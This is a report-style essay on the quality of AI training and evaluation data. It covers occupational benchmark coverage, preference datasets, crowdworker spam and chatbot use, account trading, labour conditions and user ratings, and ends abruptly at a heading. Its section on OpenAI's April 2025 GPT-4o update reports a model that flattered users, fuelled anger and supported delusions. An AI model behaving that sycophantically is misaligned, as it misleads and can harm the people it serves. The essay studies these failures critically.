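
Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) applies a stricter rule to 29 tests. A language model tags each prompt with all the O*NET tasks it involves. A task counts as covered if it has at least five prompts, and an occupation counts if at least one of its tasks is covered. By this rule, the tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (5%) and 208 of 923 occupations (23%).

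The data still leave out most of the work in a covered occupation. The average occupation has about 20 tasks, but the 208 covered occupations have 924 covered tasks in total, or about 4.4 each.

Coverage is highest in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, compared with 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners. Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations. The tests cover five of seven legal occupations, but they concentrate on lawyers and barely touch the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

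That estimate is probably too high, as Mercor acknowledges. The list of tests is incomplete and leaves out tests that the best models have already mastered. Mercor also limited the number of tests per job family, which lowers the figures for heavily tested fields such as software. On the other hand, five prompts is a low threshold. The task of preparing tax returns could count as covered on the basis of five questions about home sales, a much narrower topic.

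Mercor has a commercial interest in finding occupations that the tests don't cover, because it could sell its experts' work to fill those gaps. Mercor says it pays these experts a total of $4 million a day. Some of the 29 tests are Mercor's own, and it compared the language model's tags with human experts' tags only on those tests. Still, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had found a similar concentration on computing using the method that Mercor later adapted, so the general pattern is credible even if the 90% figure is not exact.

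### Two tests written by specialists

GDPval and *Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, are similar in size but cover different things.

| | GDPval | XpertBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 1,346 |
| Range | 44 occupations in nine sectors | More than 80 categories in seven fields |
| Minimum experience | Four years | Three years |
| Selection of experts | Interview, background check, training and quiz | Subject exam and trial task |
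| Checks | At least three human reviews per task, five on average | Another expert reviews each rubric; senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks |

OpenAI started with the sectors contributing more than 5% each to US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose work is at least 60% digital. This method favours large, well-paid occupations, which may be one reason lawyers get much more attention than court clerks. ByteDance chose broad fields instead, with the most tasks in education (329) and the fewest in healthcare (75).

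The tests also differ in how many people's experience they draw on. *Xpertbench* limited each expert to three prompts, so its tasks must come from at least 449 people. GDPval accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. It had at least five professionals per occupation, so the 30 tasks for one occupation could come from only five people.

About 61% of XpertBench's experts are affiliated with leading Chinese research institutions or elite specialist universities, while the former employers of GDPval's experts include US law firms such as Kirkland & Ellis. The law tasks in the two tests therefore probably cover partly different legal systems.

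Both tests leave out some awkward parts of professional work. GDPval excludes tasks that require proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people, and its prompts supply the full context. An accountant handling a real home sale would have to ask the couple why they moved, but a GDPval prompt would include the reason. XpertBench keeps only tasks that current models do poorly on and that have clear criteria for success, so it leaves out easy work and matters of taste.

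Spreading tasks over many occupations leaves few for each one. If a model succeeds on half of the 30 tasks for an occupation, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points, even if the tasks are a random sample of that occupation's work.

Mercor added private tasks to GDPval. Five models that scored 79% to 86% on the public tasks scored 58% to 65% on the extended test. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the extended test. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained on material resembling the public ones. In either case, the public scores poorly predicted how the models would do on other tasks from the same occupations.

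### When an average hides a loss

Even if a test covers every subject, its overall score can hide a decline in one of them. Suppose 80% of users' prompts are everyday requests and 20% need specialist knowledge. After an update, the output approval rate rises from 90% to 92% on everyday prompts and falls from 50% to 45% on specialist ones. The overall approval rate still rises, from 82% to 82.6%.

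before = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82.0

after = 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 45 = 82.6

The total has risen by 0.6 points, although people now approve fewer than half of the specialist answers. With this mix, a one-point gain on everyday prompts cancels out a four-point loss on specialist ones, so with the two-point gain here, the total would still rise if the specialist loss were anything less than eight points. A drop in a smaller subject is even easier to miss. If tax questions make up 1% of prompts, their approval rate could fall by 30 points and lower the total by only 0.3 points.

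Reporting the groups separately solves the problem only if each group is large enough. A random sample of 1,000 prompts for each version would include about 200 specialist prompts, and the standard error of the change in their approval rate would be about five points, as large as the fall. The developer would need about 800 specialist judgements per version for the fall to be twice its standard error. It can collect extra specialist judgements and then weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall approval rate.

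Real differences between subjects can be much larger than in this example. On XpertBench, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance and 42.8% in science and engineering.

### Languages and people

We can infer little from a dataset's languages about whose judgements it contains. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, built a test in 14 languages that, by their count, cover more than 68% of the world's population. But a few hundred people, all of them young graduates, could supply judgements in all 14 languages.

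Nationality is also a rough guide to what people want. Chen and colleagues used Gemini to simulate people from ten countries and judge 500 answers about public issues. Every pair of simulated nationalities agreed on fewer than 90% of answers, and some pairs agreed on fewer than 70%. These simulated differences may not match how people in those countries differ.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for advice on public speaking, and picked one of four answers to each. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to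 "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

People within each country differed widely, but the overall patterns were similar across countries. The prompts were much less political than Chen and colleagues' questions, which may be why countries differed so little. For prompts like these, a developer that hired a few people from every country could still miss much of the disagreement.

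The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers expressed secular and self-expression values. The researchers scored each person on these two kinds of values, based on the answers they chose, and counted a match if both scores were at least as high as the lowest among the models. By this measure, the models' English answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people, though the other 59% wouldn't necessarily dislike them.

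### How Community Alignment varied the answers

This uniformity limits what a preference dataset can record. Someone who wants religious comfort after a loss can't show it by choosing among four secular answers. When models generated four answers independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one with traditional values. If all prompts were alike, this would imply that each answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, since

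1 − (1 − 0.04)^4 = 0.15

Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Under the same assumption, reaching that share would take about 23 independent answers, far more than a contributor could reasonably compare.

They also tested whether a model could learn from the extra variety. GPT-4o picked the more traditional answer in each comparison, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its choices. GPT-4o then judged the trained model's answers more traditional than the original model's 49% of the time when one model had written the training answers independently of each other, 56% when 21 models had written them, and 81% when one model had deliberately varied them. Because GPT-4o made both sets of judgements, the results show that the trained model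 learned the distinction, but not that people would prefer its answers.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this method to build Community Alignment. The dataset contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 contributors from the same five countries, in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. About two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, contributors chose among three varied answers and one ordinary answer. In later turns, they wrote their own prompts and all four answers were varied. Contributors earned $28 to $90 an hour and were told to follow their own preferences rather than guess what the company wanted.

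Personal preferences have no correct answers, so the quality checks were designed to measure effort. Contributors first completed ten training tasks. About 9% of these were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt, and the project removed anyone who failed two. Contributors also explained their choices, and auditors rated a sample of the explanations. A group of 500 people from one country and language could begin the main work only after it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of its explanations medium or high quality. During the main work, contributors explained 28% of their choices, and auditors checked for copied or AI-written text. The project removed more than 350 people in all.

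Each person did ten training tasks and saw about one attention test on average, so many of them couldn't have failed two. Much of the filtering must have come from the group thresholds, which a group can meet even if some of its members are careless. The explanations can reveal people who make no effort, though Wu's participants wrote convincing ones for choices they hadn't made.

The project also had trouble recruiting a cross-section of each country. All contributors needed to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the explanations. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. In India, 69% of contributors were men and 74% were under 35. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and then selected 2,215 people who roughly matched their target populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't also match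 education. Even in the balanced US group, only 9% had no education beyond secondary school.

Community Alignment is nevertheless much broader than earlier datasets. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data came from 115 people and contain only English comparisons. PRISM, the source of the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, has 1,500 contributors but is 99% English.

### Whether training in one subject helps another

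Training a model in one subject doesn't reliably improve its performance in others, so it may not make up for gaps in coverage. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained on mathematics improved by 4.8% on programming tests, and models trained on programming improved by 15.4% on mathematics. But training on either or both barely changed performance in knowledge-intensive subjects (−0.3% on average). *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematical training helped with puzzles but often made programming worse.

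*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training in other subjects raised scores on easier mathematics and programming tests considerably more than on hard ones. Scores on logic, simulation and table tasks improved mainly when the training included those subjects. A developer who tested transfer between subjects only on easy questions could therefore wrongly conclude that it did not need specialists.

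The order in which a model is trained on different subjects can matter as much as the subjects themselves. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained only on science answered 38.3% of science questions correctly. Training on mathematics first raised this to 40.8%, but training on mathematics afterwards lowered it to 25.4%.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) provides the best evidence of transfer between professions. A model trained on medical questions also gained 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law, though its combined score on that test was still only 25.5%. A simpler version of the method gained just 1.2 points on the same test, so most of the improvement came from refining the reward. The model may have learned general habits that are useful in any profession, such as addressing every part of a question. Medical training seems less likely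 to teach it facts specific to another profession, such as the residence requirement for a home sale.

These experiments mostly used automatic checks or automatically generated rewards, and there is less evidence about human preferences. In *LegalRewardBench*, most purpose-trained reward models did much worse than the leading general-purpose models at judging legal answers. The paper suggests that preferences from general subjects hardly transfer to law, which is plausible, but the comparison didn't isolate the training data from other differences between the models. A direct test would train a reward model on general comparisons, then measure it on legal ones. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) sets out this kind of test and notes that good results on new examples from the original subject show only that the model has learned that subject's preferences.

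### More items or more checks

A developer that has to buy data for each subject must also decide how many times to check each item. With 3,000 judgements, it could cover 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. If contributors are independent and right 80% of the time, taking the majority of three votes would roughly halve the share of wrong labels but cover only a third as many items.

For training data, the evidence favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used a few labels to predict what a larger panel would say about emotions in conversations. On one dataset, the first extra label for an item reduced the prediction error by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. *Training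 Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found something similar for search engines. With the same number of labels, training on more queries with one relevant passage each put better results at the top than training on fewer queries with several relevant passages each.

Tests need more checking, because a wrong answer in the key penalizes every model that gets the question right. But thorough checking is expensive. Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce, compared with less than $1,000 for their own model-written questions, which can cover every US occupation. On 20 activities with both real and model-written questions, the two kinds ranked models fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. However, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better and closer to what professionals produce. A developer could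 use cheap questions to find subjects where a model seems weak, then have specialists write and check tasks for those subjects.

Matters of taste also need repeated judgements, because a single judgement can't show whether people split 60 to 40 on a prompt or nearly all agree. Community Alignment has choices from at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts, and its remaining choices are spread across prompts that contributors wrote themselves.

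## Spam, AI-written work and working conditions on data platforms

Collecting several judgements of each item helps only if the contributors have read it. Most contributors work from home, where a data company can't easily see whether they are guessing, copying from a chatbot or letting someone else use their account. There is good evidence that all three happen, but much less evidence about how much they harm the finished models.

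### Scale AI's work for Google

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by the business magazine *Inc.* into Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale AI's contributors helped to train Google's AI. Scale AI was to supply experts in the relevant fields, but according to its internal documents, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a GPT model.

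A former manager at Remotasks, one of Scale AI's platforms, told *Inc.* that customers asked for people with particular degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The team that assigned contributors once sent this manager's group 800 spammers, who spammed every task. Former contractors said that Scale AI often paid for the spam because it had too few people to find it all, and that some of the spammers it removed came back.

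Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. It told staff in memos to turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect AI writing. Blocking a country shuts out its honest contributors and does nothing about spammers elsewhere. Other internal documents, which Business Insider described in 2025, list nearly 1,000 people whom the company had banned by mistake. Outsiders can't calculate what share of its bans were mistakes without knowing the total number.

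A Scale AI spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place" to remove spam before delivery. Both accounts could be largely true, since Scale AI may have paid for gibberish and then filtered it out. The spam and weak vetting are well supported, but damage to Google's models is only a possibility, because there are no published figures for how much spam reached Google and nobody has compared a Google model trained with it to one trained without it. Scale AI's current checks are more elaborate.

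### Contributors who use chatbots

A contributor who copies a chatbot's answer is harder to catch than one who submits gibberish, because the copied work is fluent. The developer then pays human rates for text it could have generated itself.

Contractors have used AI to do their work on projects for OpenAI, according to documents and contractors' accounts that the news site 404 Media published in September 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that some of these projects have more than 10,000 contributors. Two of the three contractors 404 Media interviewed said that people had lost their places on the projects for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which had employed two of the three, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done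 so.

These accounts don't give a rate. The measurements come from survey research. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes partial use, where a participant gets a chatbot to help with some answers, from full delegation, where an AI agent completes the whole study with little or no human involvement.

Three studies measured partial AI use or something close to it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, trained a classifier to tell human summaries from AI-written ones. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the length of people's answers with the number of keys they pressed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or who admitted using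 AI.

| Study | Platform and year | Task | Share who seemed to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | Summarising scientific abstracts | 33% to 35% of 161 |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, 2025 | Three behavioural studies | About 9% of 928 |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Five-minute survey about drones | 8% of 50 |
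| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | The same survey | 83.7% of 49 |

The platform made the biggest difference. Xu and Malkin gave both groups the same survey and required an approval rate above 98% from everyone, which again failed to keep out poor work. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, so some may have been working together. Careless participants clicking at random could produce false reports of AI use, but pasting alone would have flagged about 80% of the group, so this barely affects the result.

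Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between the Prolific figures. Summarising an abstract is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily, whereas a survey about drones requires a few sentences of opinion. Nobody had told the people writing summaries to avoid AI, while the keystroke study found 9% despite measures to deter AI use. Xu and Malkin's 8% is also imprecise because it represents only four people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

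Different detection methods are a less likely explanation for the lower figures in 2025. In the 2023 study, 53% of people pasted something, but the classifier judged only 55% of their summaries to be AI-written, along with 9% of the rest. Counting everyone who pasted would therefore have given a higher estimate than the classifier did. Pasting is also an imperfect sign of AI use, because a person who asked a chatbot to fix the grammar and one who never read the question might both paste their answers.

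None of these figures is an estimate for AI training projects. Specialists on those projects earn more and risk losing more if a reviewer catches them using AI, but their tasks are longer and harder, which makes using it more tempting. In comparison tasks, a contributor can ask a chatbot which answer is better and select that one, leaving no text for a reviewer to examine.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about their own projects. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or had learned what to look for. These figures count researchers, so they don't measure how many answers were AI-generated. Nine of the 155 people who completed the questionnaire said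 they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

### Automated agents

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) checked whether 5,200 respondents from ten platforms had handed the whole survey to an AI agent. Prolific funded the work and built the detection tool. Retraction Watch reports in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, and about 16% of another 400, which came from Mechanical Turk.

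Even those 16% may not have been modern AI agents. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots the researchers tested on the survey did better than people on nearly all measures. Gordon therefore suspects that the flagged answers came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades. The figure differs from Xu and Malkin's 83.7% mostly because the definitions differ, since a person who pastes in a chatbot's answers isn't an automated agent.

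Sean Westwood, a political scientist who showed in 2025 that an AI agent could pass the usual survey checks, declined an invitation to work on the study. He pointed out to Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result, and that outsiders can't verify it because the company hasn't let them test its tool. Gordon and one co-author are Prolific employees.

The objection is strong. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys that agents completed and none of the 124 that people completed, but Prolific had chosen the five agents. Westwood's own agent imitates human typing and mouse movements, and only an independent test could show whether the tool would catch similar agents. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, so its results are less informative about new accounts.

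A competing study got higher numbers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed their tests for AI on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people whom they had verified in person. Prolific's figure was 6%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. If the tests catch every agent, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

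(6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4) = 3.7%

for Prolific. But people at home may be less attentive than people in a room with a researcher. If 5% of ordinary online participants fail the tests by accident, the estimate drops to about 1%, which is in line with Gordon's result. Accidents on that scale can't explain the roughly 40% who failed on Mechanical Turk.

Responses that look machine-generated may come from people answering in a language they barely know. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues showed pictures of everyday objects to Mechanical Turk participants with a history of poor data. For objects whose names differ between American and Indian English, such as the aubergine, 96% gave the Indian name. The team then interviewed suspicious participants by video and found real people, often in another country, who were taking part for the money. CloudResearch sells access to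 vetted participants, so Litman has a commercial interest, but the video interviews are strong evidence.

Some agents also refuse the work. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three commercial agents to complete their survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude completed many of the surveys but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version 7 times out of 30. The agents usually disclosed that they were AI when asked. These results apply to off-the-shelf products in early 2026, and someone running a business from fake accounts could build an agent that is less likely to refuse or to disclose that it is AI.

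### When AI use raises the score

Participants caught cheating in the keystroke study outperformed honest ones by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average cheater beat about 93% of honest participants on the measure with the largest gap. A data company that tested its contributors with gold items would have kept the cheaters and dismissed some honest participants. But the cheaters answered questionnaires less consistently, so a check for contradictions might have found some of them.

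Veselovsky and colleagues likewise found that summaries their classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' keywords, compared with 31% for the rest. The summaries labelled as AI-written were also much more similar to one another.

Xu and Malkin's result seems to point the other way. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. But 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so the comparison is nearly one between the two platforms. Xu and Malkin suggest that people who used a chatbot for the written answers may have clicked through the multiple-choice questions on their own, without paying attention.

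Whether AI use harms the data therefore depends on what the developer is buying. For the home-sale question, a chatbot that applies the residence requirement may give a better judgement than a generalist who doesn't know about it. But specialist projects collect questions that current models get wrong, so a contributor who relies on a model will often repeat its mistake. If the developer wants to know what people prefer, a chatbot's choice is the wrong data even when it is sensible.

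Copied answers also defeat the usual remedy of asking more people. Suppose three contributors judge each item, and each has a 30% chance of consulting the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict. The chatbot then controls at least two of the three votes with probability

3 × 0.3^2 × 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216

or on about one item in five. At the 9% rate from the keystroke study it would be about one item in 44. These contributors agree with one another, so reported agreement goes up as well.

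### Deterring and detecting it

Discouraging workers from using AI reduces its use but doesn't necessarily improve the data. In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 people to versions of the summarising task. Asking them directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. A vaguer request to summarise "in your own words" had no clear effect. The direct request also lowered the share of keywords people kept by 5.8%, possibly because it made them reluctant to reuse phrases from the original.

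When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, far fewer than before. But 29.4% of all participants gave useless replies such as "yes" to open questions or wrote about something unrelated, so blocking pasting didn't necessarily lead people to do the work themselves. On Prolific, a polite request not to use AI coincided with a fall from four suspected AI users in 50 to none, which could easily be chance.

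Detecting AI use after the fact risks accusing honest contributors. Suppose 9% of 10,000 contributors use AI, and a check catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 720 AI users and 455 honest people, so 39% of those flagged would be innocent. Scale AI has made this kind of error by mistakenly banning contributors.

The guidelines for OpenAI's projects tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to use detection software, because it is unreliable. They also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since an explanation would help cheats avoid detection, but it would also help honest people appeal. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-generated answers, 17 had rejected submissions, and most had relied partly on writing style or unusual speed. Speed may be a misleading sign, because suspected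 AI users in Xu and Malkin's surveys took longer than other people, although that difference could be due to chance or to the platform.

### The trade in accounts

Checking the quality of someone's work won't reveal who did it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for training language models, and on competing platforms, including Prolific. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members. Typically, the owner of a European or North American account lets someone in a poorer country do the work, and the two split the pay. One man in Kenya said the Canadian owner of the account he used gave him half.

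The motive is the difference in pay. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), citing research by Julián Posada of Yale, reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour to American doctors and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Those are different jobs, but AlgorithmWatch says Outlier also bases its rates on what is customary in each country.

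AlgorithmWatch's reporters couldn't measure the size of the trade in accounts. Some of it is fraud. They paid one seller $100 for an Outlier account, and he demanded another $50 without handing it over. Another man said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that the company was detecting some traded accounts. Outlier wouldn't say whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts.

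Work done through a borrowed account can be good. Several of the Kenyan workers said they were experienced in mathematics and science, and one said that good work kept an account open. But borrowing clearly damages the records, because they describe the account holder instead of the worker. If a developer orders tax questions from American accountants, the person using the account may be good at arithmetic but have never seen a US tax return. In a dataset meant to represent several countries, the judgements of someone in Nairobi using a Canadian account would count as Canadian. Account sharing also makes contributor approval rates and Dawid and Skene's error estimates less reliable, since both depend on one person having produced the whole record.

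### Pay and sudden closures

Companies that worry about dishonest contributors also give their workers little job security. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told thousands of people that it was ending Musen, a project for Meta that involved analysing video from Instagram and Facebook. Futurism's *Short Changed* puts the workforce at about 5,000 at its peak and quotes a contributor who had heard that the project would last until the end of the year. Mercor offered the workers places on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

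In *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, Ngo (2025) reports that one person who switched found the tasks almost identical. Mercor said Nova would provide steadier work. Mercor's head of communications called the claims inaccurate, and its chief executive said the company had always described Musen as temporary.

Other closures have been just as abrupt. Scale AI closed Remotasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, citing tighter security. According to the research that Infobae reports, the company said it had given three weeks' notice but later admitted that the Kenyan workers never received it because of "operational errors". A contributor who had worked for Yandex for two years told Bianet that his team of 30 learned by email that their project was over.

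Much of the work around the tasks is unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 long interviews with contributors to Outlier and its competitors. One British contributor on $15 an hour did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged at most $11.25 an hour. Others described going long periods without tasks, or staying up all night to claim them. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

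Some of these complaints have reached the courts. Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a California case over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not given final approval. A suit in Texas accuses Mercor of wrongly classifying lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors, and of deducting hours before paying them. Another data company, Sama, which once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is liquidating and blames lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

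Low pay and job insecurity plausibly make the data worse. Experienced people may leave, and those who stay have less reason to protect a good record if the project could end at any time. One contributor who has trained models for several companies told 404 Media that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. This is one person's account, and the contributor didn't blame pay or job insecurity. If a fifth of all choices were random, about 10% would be reversed, which hardly affected the accuracy of Wu's reward models.

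### Less time for each task

The case that deadlines lower quality is stronger, because workers can say exactly what they stopped doing. In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's AI products (article reproduced in Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*). One rater said that her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 within months, although she still had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words or more.

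Reading two such responses takes about four minutes, so the change would have cut the time left for checking them from 26 minutes to 11. Another worker said her supervisors first told her to put quality before speed, then two months later told her to "just get the numbers done".

Raters also had to judge subjects they didn't know. Late in 2024, Google told contractors working on Gemini that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One worker with no medical training had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google could use the notes to discount some of these ratings.

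When two raters disagreed, they had to meet to resolve it. One rater said that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. A consensus reached this way hides the disagreement and doesn't show which answer was right.

GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not "directly impact" its models. If so, hurried ratings would mainly make Google's assessment of its products less accurate, which could still lead it to release a worse version.

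Some payment rules add to the pressure. On some Outlier projects, contributors who exceeded the time limit got a lower rate, and then nothing if they still hadn't finished. One contributor told AlgorithmWatch that the system discarded two hours of work when time ran out. Suppose an accountant earns $15 for judging answers to the home-sale question within an hour, and nothing if she is late. If looking up the residence requirement raises her chance of running over from 5% to 25%, it costs her $3 on average, so she might well skip it and approve the answer that sounds right.

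These accounts describe contributors checking less and judging material outside their expertise. Nobody has published an experiment that shortened contributors' deadlines and then measured the effect on the trained model. Skywork's reward model gained most from contributors who could look things up, so rules that discourage this probably do some harm, but how much is unknown.

*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* registers an experiment with about 4,000 survey participants. The researchers plan to vary base pay at random, track signs of AI use, and record who returns for a follow-up survey. If higher pay reduces AI use, a data company could compare the cost of raising pay with what it now spends on detecting cheating.

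## Approval ratings in products and public rankings

People who use a finished product also judge its answers, but nobody pays them, instructs them or checks their work. Developers consult these judgements when deciding what to release, and public voting sites use them to rank models.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI rewards its models for several things at once, including giving answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data.

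The new model generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to release the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

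The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

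OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs ratings and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the sycophancy. It still calls the ratings "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so in general.

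Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the total reward for a frank answer is 0.25 points higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.10. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.15, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, so training favours it. A developer who tested only one change at a time would miss this.

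The user trial may have been accurate, since people probably did like the new model at first. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more influence, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good. The last promise is the most important and the hardest for outsiders to check, because they usually hear only about the launches that go ahead.

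### Who leaves a rating

Thumbs ratings come only from people who bother to press a button. If s is the share of users who are satisfied, u is the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and d is the chance that a dissatisfied one does, then

share of ratings that are positive = s × u/(s × u + (1 − s) × d)

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of them leave a rating, compared with 4% of dissatisfied users. Only half of the ratings will then be positive. If a warmer tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to leave a rating, the positive share rises to 67%, although no more users are satisfied.

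Assigning users to the old and new models at random doesn't solve this problem, because users still choose whether to leave a rating. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users for a rating and follow up with those who don't reply.

Users and paid raters also judge differently. A user knows what she wanted from the answer, while a rater has to guess. But raters have instructions and may lose work for ignoring them. A user who hopes she owes no tax on her home sale has little reason to look up the residence requirement. This may partly explain why Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more misplaced agreement in Chatbot Arena's votes than in Anthropic's data.

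Surge AI checked 500 of that site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward answers that look impressive without checking the facts. Surge AI sells the work of paid raters, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The figure is also suspiciously high, because Surge AI would disagree with about half of the votes even if voters chose between two answers at random. Voters can't be choosing at random across the whole site, or every model would have about the same rating.

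### How votes become a ranking

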